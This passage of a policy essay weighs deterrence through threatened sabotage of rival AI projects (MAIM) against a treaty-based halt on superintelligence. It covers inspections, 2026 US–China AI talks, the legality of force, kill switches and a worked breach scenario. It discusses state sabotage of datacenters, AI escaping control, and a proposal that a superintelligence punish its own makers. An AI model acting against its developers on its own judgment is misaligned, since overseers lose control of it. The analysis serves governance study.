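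A state could reduce its need for transparency by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project on suspicion alone. But this would make its promise not to attack a compliant rival less credible, and a rival that expects an attack either way gains little by complying.

Abecassis proposes drawing the red line earlier, at advanced chipmaking or at the concentration of chips in large datacenters. Governments can observe both to some extent from outside, so they could make the threat before they had inspectors. An earlier line would delay some benefits of advanced AI. He also suggests studying ways to combine threats with inducements, including credible assurances that states will share the benefits.

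His criticism is strongest against a version of MAIM that relies on inspections from the start and sets its red line at a recursion. It doesn't rule out a version in which rivals start by watching each other's chips and learn more later, if AI develops slowly enough.

### What a halt reveals

A halt avoids the circle because states agree to inspections at the beginning, but inspections can expose their secrets. An inspector who saw better training methods than the ones used at home could help their own country get more out of the chips it already has, which would leave it better placed if the halt collapsed. The country that is ahead has more to lose from such leaks.

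Arms inspectors have sometimes checked one fact without learning much else. Under the 1987 missile treaty, Americans stationed at a Soviet factory could X-ray part of a missile as it left, which was enough to tell whether it was a banned type. Researchers hope automated checks on AI chips could do something similar, but these still need a lot of work.

The politics may be as difficult as the technology. In November 2026 the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Nvidia had said its board had no reason to believe anyone had compromised company secrets, and China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Even so, an American president would have struggled that month to justify letting Chinese officials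 read an AI company's code.

MAIM spares governments that decision, but it doesn't protect their secrets. It relies on each side's spies being able to infiltrate the other's companies, and a spy who can find out whether AI systems are doing research can probably copy the research too. Under a halt, a state at least knows who is inspecting it and can negotiate what they see.

### What inspectors cannot settle

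States that agree to a halt still need some trust in each other, however good the inspections are, because a rival might have hidden chips or a small team working on forbidden algorithms.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a worrying precedent for a negotiated halt. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then greatly expanded a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors, and Western governments learned how big the program was mainly from scientists who defected. A halt with inspectors would be harder to cheat on, but a secret AI laboratory would need far fewer people, so there would be fewer who might reveal it.

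Inspectors cannot discover what a government will do next year, because the government may not have decided yet. China would have to trust the president who signed the agreement and every later president, and the American withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal would give it reason for doubt. The United States would have to make a similar guess about China's leaders, with less access to their debates. If either country withdrew, the other might have little time to respond.

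MAIM depends less on the goodwill of future governments than a negotiated halt does. A new president who wanted to race would face the same foreign spies and cyberattacks as the old one. This is a significant advantage for a strategy that might have to last through several changes of leadership, provided the sabotage still works.

### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House said that the dialogue would meet again by November and announced a channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear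 which incidents would justify using the channel.

The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," but the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence," or SI, to mean AI in general. The Chinese government calls the same talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had not announced a date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

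Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19. Officials may also have held a separate meeting of the dialogue that month, but apparently no English-language report of one had appeared by early December.

The summit produced little detail. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden had already affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

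Supporters of a halt can see some of this as an early step, since it resembles the first stages of MIRI's plan and a shared way to test models would help future inspectors. But neither country has accepted a limit on AI development or agreed to let the other count its chips. The promise about military AI covers only how armies use the technology, and neither side has a way to check it.

The incident channel might do more for deterrence, since a government could ask about a suspicious cyberattack before retaliating. But officials would need to know when to call and whether to believe the answer. EconoTimes cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. MAIM has no declared red lines either, since neither government has publicly said which AI projects it would sabotage.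 *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the two militaries also held talks in Washington on November 2 and 3 about preventing miscalculation.

### Political will

Trump has clearly opposed a halt. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," and VOA quotes him as opposing any attempt to "control or stifle" superintelligence. Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026) that after the Shenzhen summit Trump said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would destroy trillions of dollars of value. A ban on training more capable models would almost certainly destroy that much.

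His statements also create problems for deterrence. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters. If Chinese leaders believe him, they have a motive to sabotage American projects, but also a reason to race. They would be unlikely to accept that any American sabotage was only meant to keep the balance of power. Bessent says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that American companies must keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

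Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in datacenters abroad. Such controls make it harder for Washington to assure Beijing that it isn't simply trying to win. They also give China another reason to make its own chips. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy while it tried to develop its own. Inspectors could track a separate Chinese supply chain only with China's help, so a future halt would need more Chinese cooperation than a halt today.

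China's public position favors restraint more. Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson supported further talks with Washington but said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Giving the UN that role could conflict with MIRI's plan, which gives control to a two-member council.

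China gives up little by talking about shared safety risks while the United States refuses to slow down, and its statements don't include an offer to open Chinese laboratories. A serious American proposal would be a better test of what China wants. The statements are equally poor evidence about deterrence, because a government that makes them may or may not be preparing to sabotage its rival.

Within the United States, the administration has relied on voluntary commitments. The Associated Press reported that on September 29 Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and China is not a party to it. It might still give American auditors experience that could help with a later halt, but it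 gives a rival no information that would make sabotage less tempting.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators and coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

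The evaluators would help prepare companies for a halt by getting them used to having outsiders inside their laboratories. But companies choose their evaluators, and they would never choose an inspector from a rival government. A coordinated slowdown might also make American projects look less threatening to China, if China could see that the slowdown was real.

Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* who is now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in a November 22 essay that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He urged researchers to leave the "default path," according to VOA. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Republicans had lost ground in that month's midterm elections, but one representative's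 demand is far from becoming law, and if a law restrained only American companies, the United States would still have to persuade China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

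## Can a halt and deterrence be combined?

The two strategies already overlap, since MIRI's draft treaty lets members attack violators and Hendrycks and Khoja expect a mature MAIM to include inspections. Governments could combine them more deliberately by writing threats of sabotage into a treaty, or by starting with threats and negotiating the treaty later. They could also threaten sooner, when a rival gathers chips rather than when its AI begins to improve itself, or sign a treaty that keeps AI projects vulnerable to sabotage.

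### A treaty enforced by threat

Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement lets a member take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that any state or group, inside the agreement or outside it, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. Scher and colleagues intend these actions as a last resort. Except in an emergency, a member would first restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. An earlier version, published with *If Anyone Builds It*, obliges members to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against outsiders.

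Arms control treaties often leave such threats unspoken. Scher and colleagues state theirs openly because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement, especially against a government that thinks superintelligence would benefit it. Writing the threat down also lets them limit it. An attacker would have to publish its targets and the conditions for ending the attack, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

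These limits would give a state more assurance than it has under MAIM, where it has only its rival's promise that the sabotage will end once the bid for dominance ends. The victim would also learn from a public statement who had attacked it and why, which it does not learn from anonymous sabotage.

The draft is weaker on who decides whether to attack. An inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of both the United States and China, but Article XII appears to let any member attack on its own judgment, with the Executive Council reviewing the attack afterwards. If so, attacking a site would require less agreement than inspecting it. The Council could punish an unjustified attack, though presumably not one by the United States or China, since each has a veto. Scher and colleagues hope that short deadlines for settling disputes will persuade members to wait for a ruling, but they concede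 that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

Governments could also come to use the emergency exception routinely. Sanctions usually take months or years to take effect, and a government with real evidence that a superintelligence was nearly finished would surely call it an emergency.

### Would the force be legal?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The main exceptions are force that the Security Council authorizes and self-defense under Article 51, which applies if "an armed attack occurs." Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51, arguing that superintelligence could appear so quickly, and do so much harm, that self-defense may require acting first.

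Training an AI model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen, but applying that idea to a training run that might produce something dangerous in six months would stretch it a long way. Israel claimed self-defense when it bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, with the United States voting in favor.

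If members of a halt attacked another member to enforce it, they could argue that the member had consented by joining. The African Union's founding treaty offers some precedent, since it gives the union a right to intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide. But the UN Charter overrides other treaties that conflict with it, and lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent in advance to an attack even if it opposes the attack at the time. The argument also would not apply to states that never joined the halt.

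The draft also says that a state that leaves the agreement remains open to attack if it pursues superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite the 2006 sanctions on North Korea, imposed after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the UN Security Council imposed those sanctions, not the treaty's members acting alone, and the sanctions did not authorize force.

The safest legal route is therefore to act through the Security Council. The United States and China both have vetoes, so a coalition they led would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from Russia, Britain or France. The Council could also act before any crisis. In 2004 it required every country to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, and a similar resolution on superintelligence could bind countries that never signed the treaty. Neither approach would help against a violator that had a veto.

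MAIM has a weaker legal position than a treaty. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans threats of force as well as its use, and the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using it would be. States that announced red lines on their own could not claim that their rivals had agreed to them. Covert cyberattacks are harder to judge because lawyers disagree about how much damage one must do to count as a use of force. The law might not restrain a government that feared extinction, but it would affect whether other countries joined its sanctions, lent it airfields or sided with the victim.

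### Deterrence first, agreement later

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation." They doubt that governments will rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and think the threat of sabotage by a rival provides one. They also think wary governments would reject a halt unless they could detect and stop violations, which they would already have some ability to do under MAIM. Pressure might then bring a reluctant state into an arrangement that benefited everyone.

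Fear has led to agreements before. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. But hostile acts have also ended negotiations. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Leaders had hoped to make progress on a test ban at a summit in Paris about two weeks later, but the summit collapsed over the incident.

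Sanctions on Iran, and the offer of relief from them, led to the 2015 nuclear deal, whereas the bombing in 2025 led Iran to suspend cooperation with inspectors. This suggests that pressure helps negotiations more when the other side has something to gain by agreeing and has not yet been attacked. Iran is only one case, but it is a reason for caution about MAIM, which relies on early, mild sabotage to get a rival to negotiate.

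Barnett and Scher treat the move from threats to an agreement as an open research problem. They ask what kind of warning might bring it about, and whether a scare over misalignment would have a different effect from a scare over the balance of power. It probably would, because an AI that escaped its developers would frighten every government, including the one that built it, whereas a sudden advance by one country might only make the others more afraid of that country. Barnett and Scher also ask how states could credibly promise not to attack one another, and how they would share AI's benefits.

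Saboteurs might eventually run out of methods as their victims repair each weakness. If so, a state that threatens sabotage should offer early to give up the threat in exchange for inspections, while the threat still works. But a rival that expects its defenses to improve would have a reason to delay the deal.

Waiting could also leave states with more to undo. Barnett and Scher think that if states reached an agreement only after somebody had built AI systems able to automate research, the states might have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, because otherwise the breakout time could be very short. It looks difficult to verify that a rival has deleted every copy. Barnett and Scher are more hopeful about early agreements against secrecy, which would serve either strategy. If the major powers began to track every AI chip now, a secret datacenter would be much less likely later.

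### Drawing the line earlier

In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis proposed drawing the red line earlier, at chipmaking or large concentrations of chips. Deterrence would then be used to prevent advanced AI development altogether instead of trying to control its final stage.

By Abecassis's own seven conditions, the earlier line is easier to monitor and communicate. An advanced chip factory takes years to build, and a large datacenter is visible by satellite. States could also set a maximum number of chips at one site, which would make it harder for a rival to advance in steps too small to notice. Denial would also be easier, at least against a new factory, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Withholding those machines would prevent the factory from producing such chips without anyone having to attack it.

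The earlier line makes the deterrer's threat less credible. A government might risk war to stop a rival that was months away from superintelligence, but few people would expect it to do so over a factory that also makes chips for phones. But a rival gains much less from building a factory than from completing a superintelligence, so a milder threat might be enough to deter it.

States may also draw the line too late. Companies have already built many of the factories and datacenters, and Barnett and Scher note that existing chips may be enough for some dangerous activities. States would then have to make their rivals dismantle what they own. Schelling called this "compellence" and thought it usually harder than deterrence, because the target has to change course in public.

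A state that drew such a line would have to respect it too, or the line would look like an attempt to win the race, as American export controls do. If both powers accepted the same cap and watched each other keep it, they would achieve much of what a halt would, without a treaty. Such informal limits can work for a time. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing anything. The pause lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a long series of tests that it had prepared in secret.

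### A treaty to stay vulnerable

MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable to sabotage, but their owners have good reasons to protect them. States could agree to limit that protection. Barnett and Scher suggest banning datacenters in bunkers or on submarines, and they cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty as an example of the effort that went into keeping nuclear deterrence stable.

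The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in 1972. It allowed each country two missile defense sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and in 1974 they reduced this to one site. With defenses this limited, neither side would need to keep building missiles to overwhelm them. A joint commission discussed complaints. MIRI's draft borrows the treaty's rule against interfering with the other side's satellites and other monitoring.

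An AI version could check for bunkers in much the same way, because satellites can see large excavations. But it could not check software defenses, because a company can fix a flaw in its network overnight without anyone outside knowing that a rival's best cyberattack no longer works.

The United States left the ABM Treaty to defend itself against countries that had never signed it. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, citing terrorists and "rogue states" that might acquire missiles. He did not accuse Russia of cheating, and relations between the two countries were fairly good. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia renounced START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In 2018 Putin presented new nuclear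 weapons designed to get past American defenses and blamed the withdrawal for them.

A treaty on AI vulnerability would face this problem from the start, because owners already have to protect their datacenters against thieves, terrorists and smaller states such as Iran. Rivals might also have less time to adjust if one of them left the treaty. The United States would have needed decades to build an effective shield against Russia's missiles, if it could build one at all, but a government could make a datacenter much harder to sabotage within a few years.

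### Keeping out thieves but not rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to protect their model weights from rogue actors, while leaving destabilizing projects open to sabotage by other states. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to stop theft by non-state groups but weak enough for rival governments to see each other's progress and disrupt it. The range of security levels that meets both conditions may be narrow, and it shifts whenever criminals acquire tools that only governments used to have.

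Some security measures come close to preventing theft while leaving sabotage possible. For example, a company can make its model hard to copy by limiting how much data leaves the building, while its cooling equipment and power lines stay exposed. But many precautions, such as careful screening of employees, keep out both spies who would steal a model and spies who would spoil a training run. As security improves, covert sabotage is likely to stop working before open attacks do, leaving a rival to choose between attacking openly and doing nothing.

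Mutual kill switches, which Scher and colleagues mention as an optional safeguard, might make that choice unnecessary. Each power could shut down the other's chips without spies or missiles, and companies could otherwise make their security as strong as they liked. The switches are one possible answer to Barnett and Scher's question of what the acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be.

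However, the switches would work only on declared chips and would be a target for hackers. They could also make a crisis less stable. If armies relied on AI services in those datacenters, each government would be tempted to use its switch before the other did. A switch that paused the chips for a few days would be less dangerous in a crisis than one that disabled them for good, though it would give less protection against a determined violator.

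### Buying time

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a more general case for combining the two in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that deterrence could delay advanced AI, and that cooperation would improve the chance of solving the technical and social problems during each year of delay. Each strategy would therefore make the other more valuable. They expect the delay to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers advance without the huge datacenters that saboteurs can find.

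They also warn that deterrence could create enough hostility to undermine most cooperation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that countries working together have an 8 percent chance each year of finding a safe way forward. Their chance of success is then 34 percent over five years and 57 percent over ten. If threats of sabotage extended their time from five years to ten, but the resulting hostility halved the yearly chance, their chance over ten years would be about 34 percent, the same as over five years without the threats.

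Deterrence might also make AI itself more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that governments would train AI systems to police and outmaneuver their rivals, which could encourage the systems to seek power. Governments might do that anyway, so it is unclear how much deterrence would add to the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum firmly recommend cooperation and leave open whether states should pursue deterrence as well.

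How much hostility a threat causes probably depends on its source. A government has less reason to resent enforcement rules that it agreed to in a treaty and can also use against its rival than a red line its rival announced alone. This is a reason to write threats into an agreement rather than use them to force one.

### Punishing a violator that succeeds

Sanctions and sabotage can hurt a state whose bid for superintelligence fails, but a state that succeeds may be too powerful for anyone to punish. As a remedy, Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a public agreement that anyone who gains an advantage by breaking the rules on superintelligence should lose more than they gained. The superintelligence itself would enforce this agreement.

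Manheim reasons that a friendly superintelligence would understand treachery. If it knew that people widely condemned the violation that produced it, it might refuse to reward its makers, or might punish them. If the agreement were publicized early enough, it would spread through AI training data and be very hard to hide from the system. It could worry a violator even without every country's support. It would not set any rules, so governments would still have to negotiate them.

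This would lower the value of winning in the earlier enforcement calculation. With a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, C at 2 and k at 0.5, other states had to stop about 52 percent of attempts to break a halt in order to preserve it. If a violator believed there was a 20 percent chance that its own superintelligence would cancel the prize, they would have to stop only about 43 percent.

The proposal would deter only a government that expects its superintelligence to be friendly and willing to judge its makers. Most governments would presumably try to build one that obeyed them. Manheim answers that a system with no regard for commitments would be untrustworthy, and that building it would be self-defeating. That may be true, but it won't deter a government that disagrees. If a superintelligence built soon would be misaligned, as Barnett and Scher believe, its makers would face greater dangers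 than being judged for breaking a treaty. Manheim claims only that his proposal would shift incentives at least marginally. It would take very little to implement, so negotiators could add it to almost any agreement.

### One breach, from detection to response

Suppose a halt based on MIRI's draft has been in force for three years, and the United States and China have also prepared the cyberattacks and published the escalation ladders that MAIM calls for. A smaller member country has hidden 20,000 H100 chips in an old aluminum smelter. The chips draw about 14 megawatts, far less than a working smelter uses, so the site's electricity bills don't look suspicious. Auditors then notice that the country's chip purchases exceed its declared stock, and an engineer from the site asks for asylum abroad, which members are supposed to offer whistleblowers under the draft.

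The draft sets most of the deadlines in the table. The timetable also assumes that the Executive Council takes one day to decide.

| Day | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The United States sends its concern to the host government and the Executive Council | The engineer may be lying or mistaken |
| 1–2 | The host has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint | The host may move the chips or copy its model |
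| 5 | The host has to explain, and claims that it scrapped the missing chips | The explanation may be hard to disprove |
| 6 | The United States and China approve a challenge inspection | Either could refuse |
| 7 | The host has to admit inspectors within 24 hours, while officials watch the site and may search vehicles that leave | The host can reject individual inspectors |
| 8 onward | The Council can order the host to give up the chips, then call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions | Sanctions may work too slowly |

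If the engineer was wrong, the inspectors find a smelter and the dispute ends in about a week. Under MAIM alone, Washington might have had to choose between sabotaging the site on a defector's word and waiting for better intelligence.

If the engineer was right, the danger depends mostly on how long the host had kept its secret before the week of procedure began. At their full theoretical speed, 20,000 H100s could perform about 1.2×10^25 FLOP in seven days, which is twelve times the treaty's ceiling but only about 2 percent of a frontier training run of 5×10^26 FLOP. They could complete that run in about ten months, or closer to twenty at the speeds that real training usually achieves.

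MAIM's preparations become useful if the host refuses to switch off the chips. American and Chinese hackers could attack the cooling system, and the two governments would state publicly how the host could end the attack. With both powers on the same side, the host would struggle to find a protector. Inspectors would still have to find out whether anyone had taken a copy of the model, because destroying the chips would leave any copy intact.

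Suppose instead that the violator is China, though it could also be the United States. China expels the monitors from a declared datacenter with a million H100s, citing a military emergency, and blocks the inspection that the United States requests. A million H100s at full speed could finish a run of 5×10^26 FLOP in about six days, so the draft's procedure might be too slow even if China cooperated.

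The United States would then be back under MAIM, relying on its own spies and cyberattacks. It could cite Article XII, but if China denied having broken the agreement, it would hardly honor its promise not to retaliate. American officials would know from three years of inspections where the datacenter was and what it could do. But American companies would not have advanced their AI during those years. The president would have only a few days to decide whether China was building a superintelligence or protecting an ordinary military secret.
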